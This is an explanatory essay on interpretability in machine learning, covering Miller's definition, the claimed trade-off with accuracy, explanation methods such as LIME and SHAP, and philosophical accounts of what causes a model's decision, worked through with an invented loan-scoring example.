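# Interpretability as understanding the cause of a decision, and its claimed trade-off with accuracy

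## Predictions, accuracy and models that people cannot follow

The computer scientist Tim Miller defines interpretability in machine learning as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a model's decision. A model is a procedure that takes in facts about a case and returns an output, such as a class ("spam"), a score or a recommendation. Banks use models to sort loan applications, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients are at risk. Some models would fit on an index card. Others contain millions of numbers, and the engineers who built them often cannot say why one applicant was approved and another rejected. Many people in the field believe that the models people cannot follow are also more accurate, and that insisting on understanding therefore means accepting more mistakes. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "understand" and "accurate" mean,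 and on what there is to follow inside a model.

### Learning from labelled cases

Most of the models in this debate come from supervised learning. A lender who wants to predict which borrowers will repay starts with a table of past loans, with one row for each borrower. The columns hold the features, which are facts the lender knew at the time of the application, such as income and the number of missed payments. One more column holds the label, which records whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model then uses a new applicant's features to predict the label.

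Agreement with the training data proves little, because a flexible enough model can memorise every row, including chance details, and then do badly on new people, which is called overfitting. Developers guard against it by holding back part of the table as test data and counting mistakes only there. The error rate is the share of test cases that the model gets wrong, so 8 wrong out of 100 is an error rate of 8%, or an accuracy of 92%. A low error rate can mislead. If 5 borrowers in 100 default, a model that approves everybody has an error rate of 5% but is useless. The error rate also changes whenever the lender moves the cut-off between approval and refusal.

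A second common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), does not depend on the cut-off. Google's teaching page *Classification* defines it as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two borrowers who repaid had scores of 7 and 3, and two who defaulted had scores of 5 and 1. The repayer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a repayer and a defaulter, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.0, while coin-flipping and the model that approves everybody both have an AUC of 0.5. Google recommends the AUC for comparing two models when the classes are roughly balanced, but loan data often are not, because few borrowers default. One model can also have the lower error rate while another has the higher AUC, so a claim about which is more "accurate" can depend on the measure used.

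Both measures are only as reliable as the test data behind them. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of separately collected web pages about the same subjects, not much better than guessing. The classifier had relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. When the researchers removed many such features and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to 88.6% on held-out posts and rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by test accuracy alone would have picked the model that did worse on the web pages. In the *Introduction* to his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar describes other flaws that did not lower performance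 on the test set, including a whale detector's reliance on artefacts in the audio files.

### What there is to follow in each kind of model

The linear score is the simplest kind. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An invented lender, who will serve as the example from here on, computes

score = 2 × (income in tens of thousands) − 3 × (missed payments)

and approves anyone who scores 4 or more. Ana earns 40,000 and has missed two payments. Her score is 8 − 6 = 2, and the lender refuses her. Ben also earns 40,000 but has missed only one payment. His score is 8 − 3 = 5, and the lender approves him. Following either decision takes two multiplications and a subtraction. Real lenders use larger relatives of this rule: Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe scorecards, which assign points to each feature and sum them,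 and name credit risk as one of their uses.

In a linear model, the sign of a weight gives the direction of a feature's influence, and its size gives the strength of that influence. But if two features rise and fall together, such as income and rent, training can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily, so neither weight is a good guide to what its feature contributes. A linear model can also have too many features to be readable. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that when hundreds or thousands of features affect a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to comprehend it, even if every weight is shown.

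A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each result leads to another test or to a decision. For example, a tree might first check whether Ana has missed two or more payments. She has, so it checks whether her income is at least 50,000. It is not, so the tree refuses her application. A person can follow this refusal by tracing that one path, but the whole tree can be much harder to follow. A tree that is twenty tests deep can have more than a million endpoints, although each applicant goes through at most twenty tests. Deep trees also overfit easily, because the last few tests may separate applicants only by chance.

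A generalized additive model keeps the sum of the linear score but replaces each fixed weight with a curve. The curve for income might climb steeply up to 30,000 and then flatten, because extra money presumably matters less to someone who can already afford the instalments. A person following Ana's case would find her income on one graph and her missed payments on another, read off the two heights and add them. A model with forty features would require forty graphs. In its basic form, the model cannot represent a missed payment as a worse sign in a poor applicant than in a rich one, because each curve depends on only one feature. Mumuni and Mumuni describe an extension that adds terms for pairs of features, which a person has to read as surfaces instead of curves. They also note that when there are more than two classes, a feature can raise the score for one class and still lower that class's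 final probability if it raises the other classes' scores by more.

Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a different random sample of the data and averages their outputs. Boosting grows the trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Each step is no harder to follow than a step in an ordinary tree, but there are too many of them. With 1,000 trees of ten questions each, Ana's refusal is the combined result of up to 10,000 answers, and most of the trees will contribute something slightly different. Ribeiro and colleagues call one forest of 1,000 trees impossible to interpret without outside help. However, its features were averaged numerical codes for words, so even a single tree from that forest would have used questions that mean nothing to a person.

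A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing any negative result with zero. Training sets all the weights together. A modest network with 20 features, two layers of 100 units and one output has 12,100 weights (2,000 into the first layer, 10,000 between the layers and 100 into the output). One could check every multiplication that led to Ana's refusal and still not understand why she was refused, because nobody assigned a meaning to any of the 200 intermediate numbers, whereas each intermediate number in the lender's score relates to something recognizable, such as income or missed payments. If the input is an image, the input features do not help either, since a single pixel carries almost no information about what the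 picture shows.

A model is a black box to anyone who cannot follow its path from input to output. The usual reason is complexity, but secrecy has the same effect. If the lender never publishes the rule, the two-term score is a black box to Ana, though the loan officer can follow it easily. Skill also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a machine learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of which probabilities depend on which), while a layperson would prefer a short list of weighted features. An inherently interpretable model is one that developers limit, for example to a few terms or short rules, so that people can follow it directly. Many authors rank the families above by accuracy in roughly the reverse order of their readability, but that ranking needs its own evidence.

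### Explaining a black box from outside

A developer who prefers to keep a complex model can use a separate method to explain its decisions afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular methods. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Post-hoc explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, because the method that produces them is separate from the model.

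LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from the same paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. Suppose a forest has rejected Ana's application. LIME generates several thousand made-up applicants with different incomes and payment records and runs each one through the forest. It then fits a small linear model to the forest's outputs, giving more weight to the applicants who resemble Ana. The user decides in advance how many features this model may contain. Its weights are the explanation, and they show how much missed payments lower the forest's output and how much income raises it for applicants like Ana. The small model need not resemble the forest for other applicants. LIME uses only the forest's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model.

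Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used at most ten features per case, so the important features were known, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. They also built a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. These are good results, but on fairly easy cases. In the chapter *LIME*, Molnar calls the choice of neighbourhood the method's biggest problem with tables of data. Someone has to decide how similar a case must be to Ana's to count as near, and he sees no good way to decide, though a different choice can reverse the explanation in some cases. In his experience, repeating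 the sampling can also change it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines such sources of uncertainty in LIME.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the gap between the average prediction and the prediction for Ana. SHAP starts from the average, adds Ana's features one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction. In a complex model the order matters, since a low income may count for more once the missed payments have been added, so SHAP averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. The contributions then add up exactly to the gap. Suppose the average applicant earns 50,000 and has missed one payment,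 giving an average score of 7 under the lender's own rule. Ana's score of 2 is 5 lower, and SHAP would attribute 2 of those points to her income and 3 to her missed payments.

Those figures depend on the group Ana is compared with. In a group with an average income of 30,000, her income of 40,000 would count 2 points in her favour. Molnar warns in the chapter *Shapley Values* that such contributions cannot be used to predict how much an applicant's credit score would rise if she earned more. The lender's rule can be used for this. Another 10,000 a year would raise Ana's score to 4, and she would get the loan. Calculating the contributions exactly also becomes impractical with many features, because the number of feature combinations doubles with each one added. There are more than a million combinations at 20 features, so software usually uses a sample of them.

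Nobody needs either method to explain the lender's score. Lundberg and Lee themselves observe that a simple model is its own best explanation, and this one would fit on a slip of paper. But Ana might do the sum correctly and still wonder why a missed payment takes off three points, or why Ben got the money. That leaves open what it means to understand her refusal. The lender, meanwhile, worries that using such a simple rule may reduce accuracy. A forest or a neural network might have sorted the same applicants with fewer mistakes, and Ana might have been one of the people it got right.

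## The definition: an observer's understanding of the cause of a decision

What it would take for Ana to understand her refusal depends on how interpretability is defined. The best-known definition is "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, his survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, credits it to Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017), a short workshop paper. But other authors quote a different definition from that paper. According to Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, Biran and Cotton count a system as interpretable if its "operations can be understood by a human", either through introspection or through an explanation. *Explain To Decide* (2023) quotes the same words and treats Miller's sentence as an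 adaptation of them.

Biran and Cotton's definition is about how a system works, and a system either meets it or does not, whereas Miller's is about why a decision came out as it did and can be met to varying degrees. An engineer can know that a forest averages the outputs of 1,000 trees without knowing why it refused Ana. Ana might know that it refused her because of her missed payments without having heard of random forests.

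The dates suggest that Miller wrote the sentence himself. The first version of his survey, from June 2017, gives it as a simple definition without crediting anyone, and Biran and Cotton are not in its references. Their workshop met that August. The credit appears in a version dated August 2018, which also recommends their paper as an excellent short survey. Most likely Miller found the paper after writing his sentence and credited Biran and Cotton with a similar idea.

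Later authors changed both the credit and the words. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) credits the sentence to Miller and to Biran and Cotton together. So does *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), which puts it in quotation marks but replaces "the cause of a decision" with "the causes of a prediction". The change that caught on was from "an observer" to "a human". In the chapter *Interpretability* of his textbook, Molnar credits Miller with "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision". The same wording appears in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) and in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024), which counts it among the most quoted definitions. It is hard to tell whether these papers took "a human" from Molnar.

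Miller would probably not object to replacing "observer" with "a human", since he often writes of a "human observer". But "a human" suggests that any person would do, which loses the idea that an observer has certain knowledge and a certain amount of access to the model.

### Taking the sentence apart

Miller uses "decision" for any output of an AI system, including a category or a choice of action, which is broader than everyday usage. If a forest gives Ana a 31% chance of repaying, that number is a decision in his sense, even though nobody has refused her a loan yet. If a loan officer then overrides that output, the officer's reason lies outside the model, so the definition does not cover it.

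The definition is also hard to apply to whole models, because it refers to a single decision and a model makes many. Molnar ranks one model above another if its decisions are easier to comprehend, but this gives no way to rank a model whose decisions are easy to follow for 95 applicants in 100 and impossible to follow for the other five. Those five may well be the borderline cases, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

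The "cause" is the cause of the output, which can differ from the cause of anything in the world. Two missed payments lowered Ana's score because the lender's rule subtracts three points for each. One could understand the score completely without knowing whether missing payments makes people more likely to default. Philosophers disagree about what makes something a cause at all, but *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* sets a strict standard, under which anything less than the cause is incomplete and anything more is superfluous. Ana would have got the loan with either one fewer missed payment or another 10,000 of income. A letter that cited only the missed payments might satisfy her, but it would be incomplete because it left out her income.

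"Understand" is the hardest word of the five. Beisbart and Räz separate understanding why something is so, which requires explanatory information, from objectual understanding, a grasp of a whole subject that may not require an explanation. Miller's definition is about understanding why. A loan officer who knows the scoring system thoroughly has objectual understanding of it. Some philosophers of science, including Henk de Regt, would add an ability, such as seeing what follows from a theory without working through the full derivation. The loan officer has this ability too if she looks at an income of 40,000 and two missed payments and sees immediately that the application will fail.

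The "can" in "can understand" needs some limit, because a person with unlimited time and patience could check all the multiplications in a neural network. Paul Humphreys, whose work on computer simulations Beisbart and Räz draw on, supplies one. He calls a computation opaque if it has too many relevant steps for a person to follow in a reasonable time. That time is presumably shorter for a doctor in an emergency ward than for an auditor who has a month.

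So it matters who the observer is. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* says that observers vary in their background knowledge and in their goal in seeking an explanation. Doran and colleagues, in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017), add that some users will accept loose connections between a model's inputs and its output, while others accept only tightly constrained ones. When machine learning papers call a model interpretable without naming an observer, the intended observer often seems to be someone much like the authors.

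Miller's definition gives no unit for "degree". The word could mean the share of decisions that the observer understands, how much of each cause she grasps, how long she takes, or how many people could understand the cause. These measures can give different results. For example, an expert might understand a short rule in technical vocabulary in two seconds, while nobody else could understand it at all. Without a unit, it is harder to test whether interpretability reduces accuracy, because accuracy is a number and the definition gives at best a ranking, and only for a particular observer.

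### Interpretability, explanation and justification

For Miller, interpretability is how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Explaining the decision is one way to give the observer that understanding, and building a model whose decisions are easier to understand is another. A justification, by contrast, gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how the model reached it. Suppose the lender writes to Ana that people with two missed payments default three times as often as other people. If the figure is right, this is a decent argument for refusing her, and it would be just as good if a forest had actually refused her because of her postcode.

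Beisbart and Räz think that people who demand a "right to explanation" under the European Union's data protection law arguably want justification more than explanation. They want to know which reasons support the decision. But a lender cannot honestly report its reasons for refusing a loan without knowing something about how the refusal came about, so justification still requires some interpretability, though not a full account of the mechanism.

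Miller treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as the same thing, and Molnar follows him, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on simple models, reserves "interpretable" for models that people can follow directly. For her, a black box with a separate explanation is at most "explainable". *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) uses her definition, under which a model is interpretable to the extent that a given person can understand its decision process from the model alone.

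The supposed trade-off with accuracy depends on which usage one adopts. On Miller's usage, the lender could keep an accurate forest and make it interpretable by attaching a faithful explanation to each refusal, which would leave the forest's predictions unchanged. On Rudin's usage, those explanations would not make the forest any more interpretable. The lender would have to replace it with a different model, which might make more mistakes. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether interpretability reduces accuracy. They may also disagree about the facts, because Miller's usage avoids the trade-off only if faithful explanations are available, and Rudin considers explanations of current black boxes often unreliable.

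In Interagency Report 8367, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) also separates the terms, arguing that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements, but it defines them differently. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. Showing Ana the sum that produced her score of 2 would be an explanation, and telling her that the score means "not creditworthy by this lender's standards" would be an interpretation. This nearly reverses Rudin's vocabulary, in which a model is interpretable if people can follow its mechanism.

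*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead divides the words by audience, with "explainability" for ordinary people and "interpretability" for theorists. In *Explaining Explanations* (2018), Gilpin and colleagues use "interpretability" for a quality of explanations and contrast it with completeness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the system's workings. A printout of every multiplication behind a network's refusal would be complete but almost useless to Ana. This tension between interpretability and completeness concerns the accuracy of the explanation, and readers can easily mistake it for the claimed trade-off between interpretability and the accuracy of predictions.

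### Rival definitions

Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo (2016) defined interpretability by whether people can predict a model's results. In Molnar's version of their definition, interpretability is "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". In the version that Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) give in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, a method is interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". The second wording is more demanding, since someone can be consistently wrong, and "efficiently" also limits how long the prediction can take. Barbiero and colleagues also credit this view to Biran and Cotton and to Miller. This is a mistake, or at least a generous reading, because neither Biran and Cotton's quoted definition nor Miller's mentions prediction. Kim's test is attractive because researchers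 can run it by showing people some inputs, asking them to predict the output and counting the right answers.

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* finds this vaguer than Miller's definition but essentially consistent with it. The important difference is that a clear but entirely false story about Ana's refusal could meet their definition, because it is still in understandable terms. Miller's wording excludes it, because someone who believes in a cause that played no part does not understand the cause of the decision.

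Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) offers a taxonomy instead of a definition. Lipton separates transparency, which is about how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which is about what one can learn from a finished model without knowing how it works. He then distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time.
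- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single best solution.

The lender's score is simulatable and decomposable. If the lender fitted its two weights by a standard regression, it is algorithmically transparent as well. A model can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a short linear score whose features are anonymous codes is simulatable but not decomposable. Training methods for deep networks have much weaker guarantees than regression does. Lipton points out that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, which undercuts the case for replacing a model with a human expert on grounds of transparency alone.

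W. James Murdoch and colleagues (2019) define interpretable machine learning as the extraction of relevant knowledge about relationships that are in the data or that the model has learned. The aim need not be to understand a decision. For example, a hospital might use a model to discover that two symptoms tend to occur together, without applying it to any individual patient. Beisbart and Räz observe that extracting such knowledge is, at least on the face of it, different from understanding how a system operates.

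Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher (2020) hold, in Beisbart and Räz's summary, that the outputs of a neural network already have explanations by several standard philosophical accounts. For example, one can regard the network as a web of causes and trace the output through it. But the resulting explanation is too complex to understand. Interpretation makes an existing explanation more understandable by relating it to a second one. By this account, LIME's short list of weights interprets an explanation that already existed. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction between explanation and interpretation "rather stipulative". They argue that computer scientists work hard at explainability, which would be odd if networks were explainable without that work, and that people who try to improve interpretability want to understand a model and do not usually have an explanation in hand that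 needs interpreting. This seems right as a point about usage. But Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher do identify something that other definitions blur, which is that a full causal record of a decision can exist without helping anyone understand it.

The most formal rival is also the newest. Barbiero and colleagues complain that existing definitions do not tell anyone how to design an interpretable model, and they propose a condition that one could in principle check. Let *m* be the model, *h* the user's own way of reasoning, and *τ* a translation from the model's variables into terms the user knows. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input *x*,

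τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

On the left, the model computes an output and someone translates it into the user's terms. On the right, someone translates the input first and the user works out the answer. In Ana's case, the lender's program on the left turns (4, 2) into a score of 2, which means "refuse". On the right, the loan officer hears "earns 40,000, missed two payments" and concludes "refuse" for herself. If the two sides agree on only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable, which gives a rough way to measure the degree of interpretability.

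Any function is therefore interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. But checking every input directly soon becomes infeasible, because even ten-by-ten pictures of black or white pixels allow 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, although the usual estimates of that are around 10⁸⁰. They propose checking a small set of concepts instead, such as "red" or "one", that carry all the information in the pixels relevant to the output. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, which makes the check feasible. A user can then verify how the concepts lead to the output, but may still not know why the network detected "red".

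### Four hard cases

A decision tree with 5,000 nodes has about 2,500 endpoints. If it is reasonably balanced, each applicant passes through eleven or twelve tests, so anyone can trace Ana's refusal in a minute or two, and by Miller's definition her refusal is fairly interpretable. But nobody could keep the whole tree in mind, so a person would predict its results badly without a printout, though with one she would be right every time. Kim's definition, at least as Molnar and Barbiero quote it, does not specify whether she may use the printout. Lipton noticed the same problem with simulatability, which one can judge by the size of the whole model or by the work needed for a single run.

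A linear model with 1,000 terms is hard to understand for a different reason. If each product takes ten seconds to work out, one prediction takes almost three hours, so the model is not simulatable in practice. It is decomposable as long as the features mean something. The observer can also tell from a single weight how changing that feature would affect the score, whatever the values of the other 999. She can't always do this with the tree, because a slightly higher income might send Ana into a branch she has never seen. The observer can learn the cause of a particular refusal if five terms account for nearly all of the score. But if all 1,000 contribute about equally, there may be no cause short enough to understand, although every part of the model is clear. Lipton concluded that neither linear models nor trees are interpretable by nature, and that large ones may be less transparent than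 a compact neural network.

Suppose a clerk has worked beside the lender's model for twenty years and can always predict its decision on an application, but cannot say why. By Kim's definition, the model is as interpretable to him as a model can be. It would also pass the kind of Turing test for interpretability proposed in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025), which requires that the user can interact with the system and accurately forecast its outputs. By Miller's definition, however, the clerk seems to understand nothing. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) allows both verdicts, depending on what is visible. When only outputs are visible, it counts one system as understanding another on a given case if their outputs nearly match, so the clerk passes. When the intermediate steps are visible too, those must also match, and the clerk fails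 because he has none to show.

The clerk is less of a problem for the prediction view than he seems if he can also predict the model's decisions in cases that never arise. Suppose he is asked what the model would do if Ana had missed one payment instead of two. If he answers "approve", and is right about every such variation, he can work out the cause of her refusal by asking himself similar questions. He "can" then understand it, in Miller's sense, with a little effort. If he can predict decisions only for the usual sort of applicant, he has learned a pattern among the customers and may know very little about the model. Researchers therefore learn more from a test of predictive ability when they include unusual and invented inputs.

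Ana's position is the reverse of the clerk's. The lender has truthfully told her that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, so she knows at least a good part of why it refused her. But she does not know the weights or the cut-off, so she cannot predict the decision for the next applicant unless that person closely resembles her. She understands the decision by Miller's definition, and also by Doshi-Velez and Kim's, since the lender presented it in terms she understands. The model is hardly interpretable to her by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's definition, and on Barbiero's scale she matches it on a tiny fraction of the inputs. Unlike the loan officer, who has the rule in front of her, Ana also has to take the lender's word for the explanation. The single cause may be enough for Ana's purposes, but an auditor deciding whether the lender treats people fairly would need to know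 much more.

### Is there one concept here?

Maya Krishnan (2020) doubts that we need the notion of interpretability. As Beisbart and Räz present her argument, people want interpretability in order to achieve other goals, such as justifying their reliance on a model, dealing with discrimination, or combining a model's output with human judgement. Researchers can describe each of these goals without mentioning interpretability, so they should pursue them without relying on that notion. For example, a lender who worries about discrimination can compare refusal rates between groups. Defining interpretability in terms of understanding does not help much, since "understanding" and "explanation" are no clearer.

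The four cases give her some support. The clerk does better than Ana by one definition and worse by another, as one would expect if a single word covered several properties. Lipton had already argued that interpretability is not a monolithic concept, although he kept using the word for the separate ideas.

Beisbart and Räz reply that her conclusion is "too quick". They suggest that interpretability might be valuable in itself, because understanding is often thought to be among the ultimate goals of science. But they also say that people try to understand phenomena that seem worth studying, and a lender's forest is hardly one. Their better reply compares interpretability to money, which is useful because its owner need not know in advance what to spend it on.

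The newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues shows what they may have in mind. It relied on words like "Posting", a flaw that nobody would have listed beforehand as something to test for. Seeing which words the classifier used revealed the flaw. Without any explanation, its poor results on separately collected web pages would still have shown that something was wrong, but not what it was.

Beisbart and Räz propose treating interpretability as objectual understanding of a model, which includes answers to several types of question. They accept that this may not produce a unified picture, which concedes much of Krishnan's point. Barbiero and colleagues do offer a unified picture, but they base it entirely on matching conclusions, so the clerk meets their definition and the word "cause" no longer appears in it. Under any of these positions, a regulator who requires credit models to be "interpretable"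 would still have to specify who should understand the model and which questions they should be able to answer about it.

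## What counts as the cause of a model's decision

Miller's definition requires an observer to understand the cause of a decision, but it does not define "cause". Philosophers and computer scientists have several accounts of causation, which mostly agree about what caused Ana's refusal. They disagree about the causes of refusals that other ordinary lending rules can produce, and some of these disagreements affect what a lender can truthfully tell an applicant.

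### The but-for test

Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) builds a theory on the same idea, describing a cause as something that makes a difference compared with what would have happened without it. Both facts about Ana pass this test. One fewer missed payment would have raised her score to 5, an income of 50,000 would have raised it to 4, and either score is enough for the loan.

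Her refusal therefore has at least two causes, which is normal. In a later essay on causal explanation, Lewis gives the example of a car crash that depends on all of the following: an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. People tend to call one of these "the" cause, but his theory does not cover how they choose it, which is more a question for psychology.

Whether something counts as a cause depends on the alternative it is compared with. An income of 45,000 would have given Ana a score of 3 and another refusal, so her income made a difference compared with 50,000 but not compared with 45,000. The answer also depends on what is held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis's test typically holds the past fixed until about the moment of the imagined change. If we imagine that Ana had missed only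 one payment, her income therefore stays at 40,000. Lewis does not allow us to reason from an effect back to its causes and suppose that she missed fewer payments because she earned more.

Lewis treats passing the but-for test as enough to make something a cause, but not as necessary. He also counts one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. Ana's missed payments led to a score of 2, which led to the refusal. If she missed the payments because she lost her job, then losing her job is also a cause of the refusal, even though the lender's program has no information about jobs.

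### An applicant who fails two tests

Suppose the lender drops the score and refuses anyone who earns under 20,000 or has missed more than three payments. Carla earns 15,000 and has missed four. Either fact was enough for a refusal, so the lender would still have refused her if only one of them had been different. Neither fact passes the but-for test, so a lender who checked each one separately would find no cause.

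Philosophers call this symmetrical overdetermination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought such cases were unsuitable for testing a theory of causation because people have no clear judgements about them. Philosophers may be able to set these cases aside, but the lender still has to write something in Carla's letter.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that can handle her case. They updated it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again. All three versions describe a situation by variables and by equations that connect them. For Carla, let *L* be 1 if her income is under 20,000, *M* be 1 if she has missed more than three payments, and *R* be 1 if the lender refuses her. Otherwise each is 0. The rule is then

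R = max(L, M).

A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: the facts and the outcome are both real.
- AC2: if the facts had been different, the outcome would not have happened. In the 2015 version, one may hold any other variables at their actual values while making this change.
- AC3: no smaller set of the same facts meets the first two conditions.

The versions differ only in AC2. The 2001 and 2005 versions also let one set the other variables, within certain limits, to values they did not actually have.

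Under the 2015 version, neither Carla's low income nor her missed payments are a cause on their own. Setting *L* to 0 leaves *M* at 1, so *R* is still 1, and the same happens if only *M* is set to 0. Changing both makes *R* equal to 0, which satisfies AC2, and changing only one does not, which satisfies AC3. The cause is therefore the pair of facts, and each fact is only part of it. Under the earlier versions, we can suppose that Carla had missed no payments. Her income would then determine the decision, so it is a cause by itself, and by a similar argument so are her missed payments.

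Halpern analyzes a case with the same structure, in which lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest. He sees merit in both answers. People do call the lightning a cause and not merely part of one, but the 2015 version distinguishes this fire from one that needed both the lightning and the match, where each would be a cause in its own right. The distinction is useful to Carla because she has to fix two problems to get a loan under the actual rule, but would need to fix just one if the lender refused only people who failed both tests.

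Now suppose the program checks income first and stops as soon as it finds a reason to refuse, so it never checks Carla's payment record. This resembles another of Halpern's examples, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Halpern deals with this by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. In Carla's case, the extra variable is whether the payment test refused her, and its value is "no" because the test never ran. Raising her income while holding that variable at "no" makes the program approve her. So her low income is the cause, and her missed payments are not part of it.

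This program gives the same decision as the original rule for every possible applicant. Two models can therefore agree on all their outputs and still differ in what caused a particular decision. LIME could not show which of them refused Carla, because it uses only inputs and outputs. Miller recommends Halpern and Pearl's work to AI researchers, but his informal summary of AC2 leaves out the part about holding other variables fixed. Without that part, the pair of facts would be the cause under both programs.

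The choice of variables affects the answer in another way. Suppose the original program runs both tests and records whether an applicant failed on income only, on payments only, or on both. If we include these records as variables, Carla's income and her missed payments each become causes, even by the 2015 version. Halpern defends this result because including the records suggests that we care how the refusal came about, and without her low income it would have come about differently. He also admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and hopes only to show that his is useful. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), he had already concluded that equations alone are not enough for causation and added a theory of defaults, meaning what people normally expect to happen. A lender's program contains no such expectations, so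 if causes depend partly on them, we cannot tell from the code alone what caused a refusal.

### Changing one input at a time

Interventionist accounts hold that, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. A falling barometer reading often comes before a storm, but moving the needle by hand would not cause one, because low air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the right sort of change as "surgical", meaning that it can affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. Giving patients a drug may fail this requirement, because they might recover through a placebo effect even if the drug itself does nothing.

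The philosopher James Woodward developed one of the main versions of this view. On his account, a feature is a cause of a model's decisions if some intervention on it would change a decision, possibly with the other features held at chosen values. Income is a cause under the rule that refused Carla because, although a higher income alone would not help her, it would help someone with the same income and no missed payments. Woodward's account is therefore good for describing how a rule works in general, while Halpern and Pearl's is better for explaining a single refusal.

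Miller summarises interventionism a little differently, writing that one event causes another if and only if "any change" to the second can be brought about solely by intervening on the first. Read literally, this would mean that income is not a cause of Ana's score, because missed payments can change the score too. For income to be a cause, it is enough that changing it can produce some change in the score.

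Models are unusually easy to experiment on. An engineer can change the number of missed payments from 1 to 2, leave everything else as it was, and run the program again, testing as many combinations of inputs as time allows. Researchers can also intervene on individual units inside a neural network, although the results are harder to interpret. With small models like the lender's, the difficulty is more often that people haven't agreed on which cause they want to know about than that they lack evidence.

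### Features, computations and training data

When people talk about the cause of a model's decision, they may mean a feature of the case, a step in the computation, or something in the model's history. In Ana's case, the feature is her two missed payments, and the computation is subtracting 6 from 8 and comparing the result with 4. The history includes the past loans the lender used to set the three-point penalty for a missed payment, and somebody's choice of 4 as the cut-off. All of these can pass the but-for test. If the lender had deducted only two points for each missed payment, Ana's score would have been 8 − 4 = 4, which would have been enough. Her actual score of 2 would also have been enough if the cut-off had been 2.

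Miller illustrates the range with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods. When a user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, it mentions the animal's eight legs. When asked how it arrived at eight, it highlights the legs it counted. When asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it refers to its training examples. When the user points out that an octopus also has eight, the program replies that it was designed to classify only arthropods. The answers cite a feature, a computation, the training data and a design choice, and each gives a cause of the same label.

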